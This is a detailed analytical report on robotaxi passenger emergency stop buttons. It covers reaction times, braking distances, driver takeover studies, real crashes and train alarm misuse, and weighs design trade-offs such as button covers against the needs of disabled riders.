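| 65 mph | 5 seconds | 986 ft (10.3 s) | 722 ft (7.6 s) |

The times in brackets show how many seconds away, at the car's original speed, a stationary obstacle must be when the passenger gets the first sign of trouble.

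In the city, the car covers most of its stopping distance before it starts to brake. With the slower passenger, it travels 242 of its 284 feet at full speed, so stronger brakes would hardly help. On a motorway, braking strength matters about as much as the passenger's response time. At 65 mph, braking hard instead of gently saves 264 feet, and responding three seconds sooner saves 286.

Which control a passenger uses can matter more than how quickly they respond. In Waymo's patent, the countdown and search after a pull-over request can take about 13 seconds. If the car stayed at 30 mph until it braked, a passenger who took five seconds to respond would travel about 890 feet before a gentle stop, compared with 340 feet if they requested an emergency stop. The 550-foot difference is about four times the reduction from responding in two seconds instead of five.

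Pressing the emergency stop late can still make a crash less severe. Suppose a car traveling at 30 mph is 130 feet from a stationary obstacle, and the passenger takes two seconds to respond. Hard braking cannot stop the car in time, but it cuts the impact speed to about 22 mph and removes nearly half the car's kinetic energy.

### How much warning a hazard gives

A child who steps out from between parked cars may be only a second away. At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet in that second, and it needs 42 feet to stop once it brakes hard. No passenger could notice the child and press a button in the time left, so the automated driving system (ADS) has to brake by itself.

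In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). If that driver had also been going 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², the brakes would have been on for only about a fifth of a second before impact. A passenger with a stop button would almost certainly have pressed it too late to change the car's speed.

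Philip Koopman objected that a careful driver would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently during the school drop-off or taking another route. His point also applies to passengers, who may have ten seconds after seeing a crowd of children ahead to ask the car to slow down, if it accepts such requests.

If a robotaxi on a motorway is following two seconds behind another car and both can brake equally hard, the robotaxi must start braking no more than two seconds after the other car does to avoid hitting it. With a system delay of half a second, the passenger has 1.5 seconds to respond, which is too little even for the attentive passenger in the example.

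Red lights, barriers and stationary queues are visible from much further away. Under US guidance, traffic signals should be visible from at least 270 feet where traffic moves at 30 mph. That seems far enough for an attentive passenger to act in time, but the passenger may see the red light well before realizing that the car will run it.

Suppose a car normally brakes for red lights at 3 m/s². From 30 mph, it starts braking 98 feet from the stop line, and until then a passenger can't tell a faulty car from a working one. If the car doesn't slow at that point, hard braking could still stop it in 42 feet. It covers the other 56 feet in 1.3 seconds. The system delay takes up about 0.5 seconds of that, which leaves the passenger about 0.8 seconds to notice, judge, decide, reach and press.

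In general, the time available is *v*/2 × (1/*a* − 1/*b*), minus the system delay, where *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its normal braking and *b* is its hardest braking. At 65 mph, the passenger gets about 2.3 seconds, because the car normally starts braking much further back than it would need to if it braked as hard as it could. Passengers could gain time by pressing the emergency stop earlier, but they would also stop cars that were about to brake anyway.

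The car could give passengers better evidence of trouble by showing on its screen each red light it has detected and where it plans to stop. Passengers could then notice that a light was missing from the screen before the car was due to brake, but only if they were looking at it.

### Experiments with passengers

No published experiment seems to have timed how quickly passengers press a stop control in response to a hazard. The few studies that gave passengers a button measured other things.

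Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues took 119 people on 62 rides in a small automated shuttle in Berlin for *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (2020). A safety steward had to be on board, but the researchers introduced the steward as a note-taker so that riders would feel more independent. They also told riders they could press the emergency button. Riders pressed it on 28 of the rides, and said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react.

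This is good evidence that people will try a button when they have permission and nothing is at stake, but it doesn't show how quickly they would find and press one in danger. The shuttle's top speed was also only 13 km/h, about 8 mph. With a two-second response, half a second of system delay and gentle braking, it would stop in about 37 feet. Several riders told the researchers that the low speed made them feel safe, and the short stopping distance supports their view.

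A later experiment, *When Three Share the Ride*, put 36 people aged 18 to 30 into virtual reality in groups of three. Each group took four ten-minute rides. The car drove itself on two of them, and a member of the group drove on the other two. Passengers held down a trigger on a hand controller whenever they lost trust in the car or driver. Some rides were calm, with an ordinary motorway exit, and others were urgent, with a roadblock and an overturned car.

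Passengers in the self-driving car held the trigger longer during the calm ride (5.6 percent of the time, or about 33 seconds) than during the urgent one (2.5 percent, or about 15 seconds). This may be because passengers on the urgent ride could see the car dealing with the roadblock and the overturned vehicle, while on the calm ride they could see no reason for anything it did that seemed odd. Afterwards, 11 of the 12 groups discussed the car's driving, and eight mentioned missing or unclear signals, such as its indicators.

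In *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), participants pressed a button on a steering wheel when the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. People who pressed it more tended to feel less safe, but the correlation was weak (−0.31). Pressing was even more weakly correlated with wanting to take over (0.15), and the researchers did not consider that correlation significant.

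In both experiments, participants pressed the button to report unease. A person may do that much sooner than they would stop a car in traffic, and these participants did not have to find a control or lean forward to reach it. In the Department for Transport's virtual taxi, which did include emergencies, participants had no working stop button.

Researchers could fill this gap using a simulator with a back seat and a working stop control. Passengers would wear seat belts and be free to use their phones. The simulated car would fail without warning late in the ride, after the novelty had worn off. The researchers would record how long each passenger took to press the stop control and count those who never did.

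### Drivers taking over from automation

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest evidence comes from drivers. Level 3 cars depend on a person who can take over, so researchers have measured how long this takes. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

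Part of that range reflects how much time drivers had. They took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over when a crash was no more than eight seconds away or researchers had asked them to respond as fast as possible. The average was 3.95 seconds when no crash was expected or one was at least 15 seconds away. Drivers who have more time use it to look around and get into position, so a slow takeover does not always mean the driver could not have been faster.

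In experiments that changed one condition at a time, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Those who began with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers, although fewer studies tested closed eyes. People were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Age had no clear effect.

Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 to take control in a simulator at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels half a mile in the longest of those times. Eriksson and Stanton reported in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) that drivers with another task were slower and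 more variable. The longest times are weak evidence of how people respond in emergencies, but they may be a fair guide to how long people take when they do not yet realise that they are in one.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with some drivers needing much longer than average. They recommend adjusting the time allowed for a takeover to suit the driver and the situation.

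They also warn that results from real cars can differ from those in simulators. Using 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, they calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies. The people at the wheel were probably trained test drivers, so this figure shows how quickly practiced, attentive people can react and is a poor estimate for a passenger.

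Alerts also shorten takeover times, though researchers disagree about how much. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analysed 51 studies in their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* and associated alerts with takeover times 64.7 percent shorter, which would mean that a driver without an alert needs nearly three times as long. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments and found a reduction of only 0.58 seconds. Their comparisons better isolate the effect of the alert, because the conditions otherwise had much in common.

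### When nothing prompts the driver

A passenger's situation is most like that of a driver whose automation fails without warning. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In another experiment, drivers who had six seconds to take over detected 49 percent of the hazards, compared with 29 percent for those who had three seconds.

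The results were better in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022). When the simulated automation lost track of the vehicle ahead and pressed the accelerator, five of the 24 participants crashed. The other 19 avoided a collision, but they were in the driver's seat with a brake pedal.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues gave people even less time in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020). Their 48 participants steered a simulated car at 60 km/h (37 mph), and the automation took over only when a pedestrian, deer or vehicle appeared about one second ahead. It steered around the first eight obstacles. On the last trial, it did nothing for half the participants, and 12 of those 24 hit the obstacle. The participants were already holding the wheel and looking at the road, but they had learned to expect help.

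The same experiment gives a reason to keep people out of last-second manoeuvres when the automation is working. The group whose steering had no effect during those manoeuvres hit none of 128 obstacles, while the group that could most easily overpower the automation hit 29. A stop button interferes less than a steering wheel, but braking at the wrong moment could still spoil a swerve.

### How passengers differ from drivers

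Passengers would probably react more slowly than the drivers in these studies. Most of the drivers received an alert, whereas a passenger usually has to notice the problem unprompted. The drivers also knew that taking over was their job, while a robotaxi company tells its passengers that they can relax. Even in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), where a simulated car heads towards a motorcycle without warning, participants were told to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely.

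Many passengers read, talk, watch films or sleep during the ride. Others face the wrong way or sit too far from the control. In many experiments, drivers take over from the automated system several times, but most passengers will never have pressed a stop control before they need one.

The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes drivers look faster than they are. The same omission would matter far more for passengers, because a passenger who sleeps through the danger has no response time to record.

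A passenger has some advantages over a driver who must take over a moving car. Pressing a button is simpler, because the passenger does not have to find the pedals, check the mirrors or choose between braking and steering. Sekadakis and Yannis associated quicker takeovers with sharper manoeuvres and moderately more crashes, but a passenger can press the button quickly and leave the steering to the ADS. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes an experiment in which drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. Their average response time of 0.87 seconds was among the shortest in the collection.

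A simple control is unlikely to make up for a passenger's inattention. A passenger who is watching the road, understands the danger and has a hand near the button would probably take about two seconds to press it. One who is awake but looking at a phone could plausibly take five. A safety case for a robotaxi should assume that many passengers will not press the button at all.

### The supervisor in Tempe

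The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 shows that a paid supervisor with a brake pedal can still fail to stop a car in time. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the test car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit her 5.6 seconds later.

In that time the car would cover about 360 feet. Hard braking from 44 mph takes about 90 feet, so a person who saw her at the same moment could have started braking around four seconds later and still stopped short of her. A person may not have seen her as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

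The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, when the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and too close to stop in time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked after it.

The automation gave the safety operator almost no help. It kept changing its classification of Herzberg and failed to predict her path. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

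The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. The company had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Long stretches of uneventful automated driving make it hard to keep watching, even for an operator with training, a wage and a seat behind the wheel. A passenger has none of these reasons to watch the road, even in a car with a stop button.

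### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. The monitor was there to watch the road but could not reach the pedals, and relied on the on-screen Stop in Lane button. Observers also saw monitors resting a thumb on the button that opens the door, and some guessed that it worked as a second stop. That would resemble the Cybercab's door lever, but the monitors' thumb position does not prove it.

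Stop in Lane was well suited to the incident in which a delivery lorry began parking in front of the car. If the car was moving at 10 mph, the monitor responded in one second and the system took another half second, the car would travel about 27 feet before hard braking stopped it. At 65 mph, with the same delays, it would travel about 340 feet.

Tesla seems to have recognised the difference when it added motorway trips in Austin in September 2025. It moved the monitor to the driver's seat for those rides and described this as a cautious first step. A monitor in that seat can brake directly and steer out of a lane, which is often better than stopping in it.

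A monitor with a button may also wait too long. When one Tesla kept circling a car park, a remote agent, not the monitor, stopped it. The monitor may have judged the circling harmless. Tesla began removing monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026, and it does not seem to have published how often they pressed the button or how long they took to press it. Those records would be the best available evidence on people who have a stop control but no pedals, though passengers would almost certainly do worse than monitors.

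### Collisions a few seconds away

If a crash is less than about three seconds away, a passenger's stop control will rarely prevent it. At 30 mph, the attentive passenger in the example needs 3.5 seconds of warning, even with hard braking. The ADS normally detects the hazard sooner than the passenger and can brake on its own. The passenger can help only by noticing a hazard that the ADS has missed.

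When a passenger has roughly three to eight seconds to act, the outcome depends on the person and the car's speed. A passenger who is already watching might stop a car heading for a barrier it has failed to recognise, or at least reduce the force of the impact, but one who has to put down a phone first probably will not. A company therefore cannot rely on the button to protect against collisions, although it may save a few passengers' lives.

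Slower driving gives a passenger more time to act, in large part because the car takes longer to reach the same obstacle. At 15 mph, a passenger who takes two seconds to respond needs about 66 feet, or 3 seconds, of warning if the car brakes hard. On a busy street, asking the car early to slow down could therefore help more than pressing an emergency button late.

### Faults that unfold over minutes

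The Department for Transport worked with transport charities and other organisations to choose the six emergencies in its study, looking for those that were common, likely or especially worrying. Only one was a collision, and no stop button could have prevented it, because the taxi was already stationary. Passengers would probably have had time to act in the emergencies involving the missed library stop and the flooded road.

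A wrong route is the easiest of these faults to deal with. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that drove in circles round a car park with a passenger inside. After the first two circuits, taking 20 seconds rather than two to ask for a stop would have made little difference. He needed a command that the car would carry out, or a member of staff who could give one. An ordinary pull-over request is enough for this kind of fault, and stopping in traffic could make the situation worse.

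Repeated red-light running is more dangerous, but the first mistake alerts the passenger that the car may make another. Suppose the next junction is 660 feet away. At 30 mph, the car will reach it in 15 seconds. A passenger who takes five seconds to recover from the shock and press an emergency stop will bring the car to a gentle halt in 340 feet, well before the junction. If they ask the car to pull over instead, and it spends 13 seconds on the countdown and search, it will need 890 feet to stop and may run the second light while looking for somewhere to park.

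Jeremy Clarkson's account of his Cybercab ride fits this pattern. He could do little about the first red light, but he was worried for about ten minutes, so he had time to ask for a stop before any later one.

Flooding lies in between. Rain may have been falling for half an hour, giving an alert passenger time to worry, but the passenger may not see the water until the car rounds the last bend. At 20 mph, if the passenger takes five seconds to respond and the car brakes gently, it travels about 205 feet before stopping. Stopping on dry road gives staff a chance to reroute the car, but stopping in rising water may leave the passenger worse off than before. The passenger should press the stop button as soon as the car heads for the water, and the car should be able to calculate whether it can stop before reaching it.

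In all these cases, the system delay and the choice of stopping place matter more than a fast reaction.

### Dangers inside the cabin

When smoke comes from under a seat, the danger grows for as long as the passenger stays in the car. There is no obstacle ahead to stop short of, so the useful measure is the time from the first sign of smoke until the passenger can get out. At 30 mph, the car takes 10 seconds to come to a stop: five seconds for the passenger to respond, half a second of system delay and 4.5 seconds of gentle braking. At 65 mph, the total is about 15 seconds.

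A smoke detector connected to the ADS could save most of the response time, but a passenger may smell burning before a detector responds. This is the strongest case for an emergency stop, because the ADS may have no other way to detect the fire and the passenger's report does not contradict what its sensors show of the road. Searching for a parking space also prolongs the passenger's exposure to smoke. In the hypothetical robotaxi, the 30-second drive to a gap in the parked cars probably took much longer than the passenger's hesitation and missed tap.

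On a motorway, the fastest stop may not be the best one. Reaching the hard shoulder might take an extra ten seconds, but the passenger would not have to get out into 65 mph traffic. The delay is probably worth it for light smoke but may not be for flames, and only the passenger can tell the car which it is.

Stopping the car may not help a passenger who is ill. Someone with chest pain may be able to press the stop button within seconds, but they need a call to someone who can send an ambulance to meet the car or direct the car to a hospital, and they may be better off if the car keeps driving. If a passenger is choking or bleeding and another passenger can help, stopping gives the helper a steady place to work.

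Stopping also does little by itself against a violent fellow passenger. Ten seconds is a long time to be under attack, and the attacker is still in the car when it stops. A stop helps if the victim can get out or people outside can intervene. On an empty road at night, it might be safer to keep driving towards a police station with staff on the line. A button that both stops the car and opens a call would let staff help the victim decide whether to stop, although the car would already be slowing down.

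## Accidental, needless and hostile stops

A stop button that a frightened passenger can press quickly is also easy to press by mistake. A child may try it out of curiosity, and an adult may use it because the car has gone past their house. A needless stop can throw passengers around, surprise the driver behind and leave the car blocking a lane. Railways have had this problem since the nineteenth century, and most of the evidence on how people misuse stop controls comes from trains.

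### Injuries inside the car

On 20 February 2020, an automated shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked sharply while pulling away from a stop at 7.1 mph, and a 44-year-old woman fell from her seat, Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported. No passenger had asked the shuttle to stop, and Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme that ran the service, traced the braking to a slight deviation in the steering. EasyMile, the French company behind the shuttle, said the vehicle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety", according to Insurance Journal.

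NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles nationwide. In May it approved a plan for their return with six corrective actions, according to Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*. EasyMile had to update the software, and the shuttles had to have seat belts and carry no standing passengers. Smart Columbus warned that its own adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not prevent them all.

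The low speed did not protect the woman, because whether an unbelted person slides off a seat depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. If friction with a smooth, level seat can resist about three-tenths of a person's weight, the person starts to slide once braking exceeds about 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. At 7 m/s², a shuttle doing 7.1 mph stops in less than half a second, before most people could grab a rail. A belt prevents this kind of fall, but a passenger who unbuckles to reach a distant stop button could be hurt when the vehicle brakes.

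Seat belts do not prevent every injury. In late summer 2026, TechCrunch used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, to report on injuries to people who test Waymo and Zoox cars. Sudden braking and swerving led to at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. The cars often braked for debris that was not there, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

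These figures don't measure how likely a hard stop is to hurt a passenger. OSHA collects reports about employees, and its reporting rules are narrow, so the data omit passengers and probably many minor injuries. The totals also rose as the companies drove more test miles, and some of the Waymo injuries happened in depots, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. Many of the vehicles were modified Toyota Highlanders, not the cars riders use. But the data do show that braking alone can injure a working adult in an ordinary car seat. A passenger who is frail or turned sideways may be easier to hurt.

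### The traffic behind

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph and another car is following too closely, one second (44 feet) behind. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 7 m/s², the other car will hit it at about 22 mph. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind can stop in time.

The gentler stop takes about two and a half seconds longer. If a passenger has smelled smoke, that short delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash. It would be too long if the car were heading for a wall, but a passenger can rarely press a button soon enough to prevent that kind of collision. A car should therefore brake gently by default when a passenger asks it to stop, and brake harder if its sensors detect something ahead.

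Needless hard braking can endanger other people on the road. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers an investigation of 258 Zoox vehicles and concludes that hard braking contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone not protected by a car, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. In one case, a motorcyclist weaved through traffic, came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and moved across the lane. According to Zoox's account in an NHTSA recall document, the automated driving system (ADS) wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Zoox changed its software and recalled the vehicles.

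The software, not a passenger, triggered the braking in those cases. A stop that a passenger requests could be gentler, but it would surprise the driver behind just as much, since nobody outside the car can see why it is slowing. A 2023 study found that self-driving cars were twice as likely as human-driven cars to be in rear-end collisions, though Waymo disputed this with its own data.

A stopped car is still a hazard, especially on a motorway. A driver who looks away for three seconds at 65 mph travels 286 feet, and may look up to find a stationary robotaxi in the lane. This could have happened to some drivers during the Wuhan shutdown.

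In a city, a stopped car is more likely to delay people than to cause a serious crash, but some of those people may be on their way to an emergency. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, city officials called a public safety meeting, which Waymo declined to attend, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026). A passenger's needless emergency stop on a narrow street could also block an ambulance. Once staff have checked that nobody is in danger, they should be able to get the car moving again quickly.

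### How often train passengers pull the alarm

People pulled emergency brakes on the New York subway 1,748 times in 2023, but only 30 of those pulls were for real emergencies, according to Fox 5 New York's *Pranksters pulling emergency brakes on subways pose real danger to passengers*. The 1,748 pulls caused more than 7,365 delays, about four per pull. In Toronto, passengers had set off 2,677 subway alarms by late November 2014, and about two-thirds were not for emergencies, according to Toronto Observer's *TTC unveils new campaign for emergency alarms on subways* (2014). Card-Jones, in *Greater Anglia trains suffers 17 hours of rail delays*, reported 89 alarms on one English operator's trains between April and early September 2021. A passenger needed help in 13 percent of them.

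The share of genuine alarms ranges from under 2 percent in New York to about a third in Toronto. Part of the difference is probably because pulling the handle in New York stops the train, whereas Toronto's alarm is for requesting assistance. Each operator also decides for itself what counts as an emergency.

Needless alarms are still rare compared with the number of journeys. Passengers on British trains used emergency, door and communication alarms more than 8,500 times in the year to August 2019, according to BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*. This caused over 174,000 minutes of delay, about 20 minutes per alarm. Passengers made about 1.8 billion rail journeys a year, so they used an alarm roughly once every 210,000 journeys. At that rate, Waymo's riders in California would stop a car about once every four days.

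The rate in robotaxis could be much higher. A train carriage has a few handles for dozens of people, who can see anyone who pulls one, while a robotaxi might have a button beside every seat and only one person on board. On the small shuttle in Berlin, riders who had permission to press the emergency button often did so just to see what would happen. But a robotaxi company, unlike a railway, knows who booked the ride and can look at the cabin video.

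Many needless alarms have an understandable cause. One passenger near Zurich woke up during the morning rush, realised he had missed his stop and pulled the emergency brake. The train happened to stop at a critical junction, which disrupted 176 trains, according to The Local's *Sleepy passenger causes Swiss train chaos* (2012). A passenger on a packed train from Reading to London thought someone in the crush might have pressed the alarm by accident.

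Moving a vehicle after an emergency stop is sometimes more dangerous than the stop itself. On 4 January 2024, a vandal pulled the brake cords in five cars of a New York subway train. The crew could not reset all the brakes, so they took the train out of service and moved it north, where it collided with another train. The crash injured 22 passengers and three crew members, and federal investigators blamed the vandalism and a breakdown in radio communication, according to amNewYork. Robotaxi companies need a careful procedure for restarting a car after a false alarm, especially if a police officer or an employee has to move it by hand.

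### Why some trains do not stop at once

A train in a tunnel is a bad place to fight a fire or wait for an ambulance, so some railways delay the stop. In Frankfurt, pulling the handle stops an underground train immediately while it is in the station. A few seconds after the train leaves, an override takes effect, and if someone pulls the handle, the train continues to the next station. VGF, the city's transport operator, explains in *What to do in an emergency* that staff can evacuate people and put out fires much faster at a station. The handles in Frankfurt's trams always stop the tram at once.

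The planners of the Brenner Base Tunnel, a long railway tunnel under the Alps, apply the same principle. A burning train should continue to the next emergency station, where passengers can leave through connecting passages with fresh air (BBT SE, *The Brenner Base Tunnel*). New York's transport authority also advises passengers not to pull the brake, especially in a tunnel, unless the train's movement is itself the danger (MTA, *In an emergency*). In 2010, someone pulled the brake after a stabbing on a subway train between stations, trapping everyone in the dark with the attacker (Gothamist, *Why riders can easily trip emergency brakes on NYC’s subway trains*, 2024).

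Robotaxis could distinguish between places in much the same way. A city street is usually more like Frankfurt's tram lines, because passengers can step out and help can reach them. A road tunnel or a long bridge without a shoulder is more like the underground. If the tunnel exit is 20 seconds away and the car can still drive, it should probably leave the tunnel before stopping, but it should tell its passengers that it has accepted their request and when it will stop.

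Delaying a stop is dangerous if the driver or system controlling the vehicle has failed. DW's *Passengers stop runaway tram with unconscious driver* describes a case in Bonn, Germany, where witnesses told police that pulling the emergency lever did not slow the tram. Two men broke open the driver's door, injuring their hands, and a woman phoned the operator, where an employee explained how to stop the tram. Prosecutors looked into whether a technical defect had contributed. But if the lever was designed only to alert the driver, it could not help once the driver was unconscious.

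The European standard for alarms on mainline trains deals with this risk. According to the standards body BSI, the driver may keep the train moving until it reaches a safe location, but the train must stop automatically if it is at a platform or the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. A separate controller could protect robotaxi passengers similarly by stopping the car if the ADS did not acknowledge their request. As on a train, acknowledging the request should give the ADS time to reach a better place to stop but should not allow it to ignore the request.

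### Stop controls in lifts and coaches

In many newer passenger lifts, the stop switch is behind a locked panel or needs a key, and passengers have a button for calling help instead. This makes sense because stopping between floors rarely helps anyone. It traps the people inside, and an attacker could use a switch within reach to keep a victim there. AVSC's comparison between a lift's stop button and a robotaxi's therefore relies on a control that passengers in many lifts can no longer use. A robotaxi has more reason to offer a stop button, since its passengers can usually get out once it stops.

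Some Japanese coaches have a stop button that passengers can press if the driver collapses. The coach waits about three seconds before it brakes, so that a driver who is still conscious can cancel a mistaken press. A robotaxi could have the same delay, but it has no driver to cancel the stop. Remote staff would have to answer the alert, open the cabin video and work out what was wrong within three seconds, which they would seldom manage. The delay would therefore prevent few needless stops, and at 30 mph the car would travel 132 feet before it began to brake.

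### Deterrents and the people they shut out

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguished misuse from abuse in its 2019 recommendations. Misuse means using the control wrongly because of a poor understanding of it, while abuse means deliberately defeating a safety measure to make the car do something its designers did not intend. The consortium suggested warning labels, two-motion activation and careful placement as deterrents, and thought that companies might also need policies like those for emergency stops on trains. It also asked designers to consider passengers who might be unable to activate the control. It left the question of which deterrents work best to further research.

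The same paper lets passengers decide what an emergency is, then presumes that any use outside an emergency is misuse or abuse. Companies and passengers will disagree about what counts as an emergency. Sam Jennings, a wheelchair user in London, told BBC News that she might have to use a train's alarm because staff often failed to meet her with a ramp. "If I can't get off at my stop - that's an emergency for me," she said. A director of the train company agreed that she would have been justified.

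All of the common deterrents can make the control harder to use for someone who needs it.

| Deterrent | What it helps to prevent | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Hinged cover | Knocks from an elbow, a bag or a small child | People who cannot get a finger under the edge; blind riders who mistake it for a blank panel |
| Two-motion activation, such as turn and push | Any single accidental contact | People who cannot twist or grip; people who panic and make only the first movement |
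| Warning label | Honest mistakes about what the button does | People who cannot see or read it; anxious riders who doubt that their emergency counts |
| High or distant placement | Presses by young children | Short or belted passengers; many wheelchair users |
| Fine | Pranks by people who expect to be caught | People who are not sure the danger is real |
| Spoken confirmation | Mistaken presses, if the rider answers | Deaf riders; people who cannot speak clearly or are choking |
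| Chance to cancel | Mistaken presses that the rider notices | Nobody, if the car slows meanwhile; but an attacker could cancel a victim's request |

Fines have not stopped the pranks in New York, where pulling the brake without an emergency carries a $100 fine, according to amNewYork. The vandals who set off the January 2024 collision got away. A robotaxi company could identify people more easily, although the account holder may not be the person who pressed the button. The greater problem is that fines could discourage honest passengers from pressing it. The woman in the hypothetical smoke-filled robotaxi already hesitated, and a possible $100 charge could have made her wait longer. A company should charge only for presses that the video shows to be deliberate pranks, and should tell riders clearly that they won't be charged for mistakes.

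New York has also tried covers. Its older subway cars have a cord with an exposed red handle, while the newer ones keep the handle in a small compartment that passengers have to open. That probably prevents accidental pulls, but it does little to discourage vandals. The city's transport authority has kept the cords despite almost 60 needless pulls for every genuine one. It told Gothamist that no rule requires them and that it keeps them as good safety practice.

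Making alarms easier to reach can also lead to accidental use. Accessibility rules require alarms on modern British trains to be easy to reach and use, and in some accessible toilets passengers have confused the alarm with the door or flush control. On some trains, the toilet alarm now alerts the crew without applying the brakes. A robotaxi designer could avoid this confusion by giving the stop button a different shape and position from every other control.

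A good pull-over command may be the deterrent with the fewest drawbacks. The passenger near Zurich pulled the emergency brake because he had missed his station, and Greater Anglia told BBC News that some of its needless alarms had the same cause. A robotaxi rider who has missed a turning will have little reason to use the emergency stop if the pull-over command ends the ride within a block or two. If the car drives on for several minutes, riders will soon learn to use the emergency stop instead.

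### A cover over the button

Suppose a robotaxi has a stop button on the panel beside the right rear seat, where a belted passenger can reach it. A four-year-old sitting there could hit it with a toy. A hinged cover would prevent this, but it would also keep the button from a woman with severe arthritis who can press it with the side of her fist but cannot hook a finger under the cover to lift it.

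A federal rule requires that passengers be able to work a bus's stop-request control with one hand. The rule does not apply to the robotaxi, but some covers would fail it if it did. A cover that springs shut would fail because the passenger has to hold it up with one hand while pressing with the other. A cover that stays open might pass, but the woman would still have to open it.

The size of the conflict depends on four rates that nobody has published. For illustration, suppose that passengers press an uncovered button by accident on one ride in 20,000, about ten times the rate of alarms on British trains, and that a cover prevents four-fifths of these presses. Suppose also that someone needs the button in an emergency on one ride in 100,000, and that 2 percent of passengers cannot open the cover. With 51,000 rides a day, the cover would prevent about two accidental stops a day and would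 stop a passenger from using the button in an emergency about once every 98 days. That is 200 accidental stops prevented for each passenger who needed the button and could not use it.

The cover reduces harm overall only if an average accidental stop does more than one two-hundredth as much harm as leaving that person unable to stop the car. A sudden halt in a motorway lane might well do that much harm, but a gentle stop on a quiet street almost certainly would not. The cover would also benefit all passengers while harming only disabled people, which would be hard to defend even if it reduced harm overall.

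A better solution is to make an accidental press less harmful. The button could be large, raised and uncovered, so that the woman with arthritis could still press it with her fist. If it responded only after being held down for one second, a knock from a toy would do nothing, though at 30 mph the car would travel another 44 feet in that time. For people whose hands shake, the car could add up several short presses. Once the button had responded, the car would slow gently and announce the stop, and a parent could cancel it from a separate control before the car stopped. A child who leaned on the button would then cause only a few seconds of slow driving.

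That design would need a trial with real passengers, because holding a button is less obvious than pressing it, and a frightened person may jab it and let go. A vibration and a light that fills up around the button during the second would help most people understand that they have to keep pressing.

### When stopping is the danger

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed the street in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows and tried to lift the car and open its locked doors. He yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. A police report supported Fulop's account, according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), the Star's reprint of a New York Times article.

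Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by, so the man could hold the car in place by staying near it. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. The support staff stayed on the phone but told them that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived soon afterwards.

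A stop button would not have helped the passengers, who needed the car to drive away. A taxi driver would probably have driven off as soon as the man started punching the windows. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

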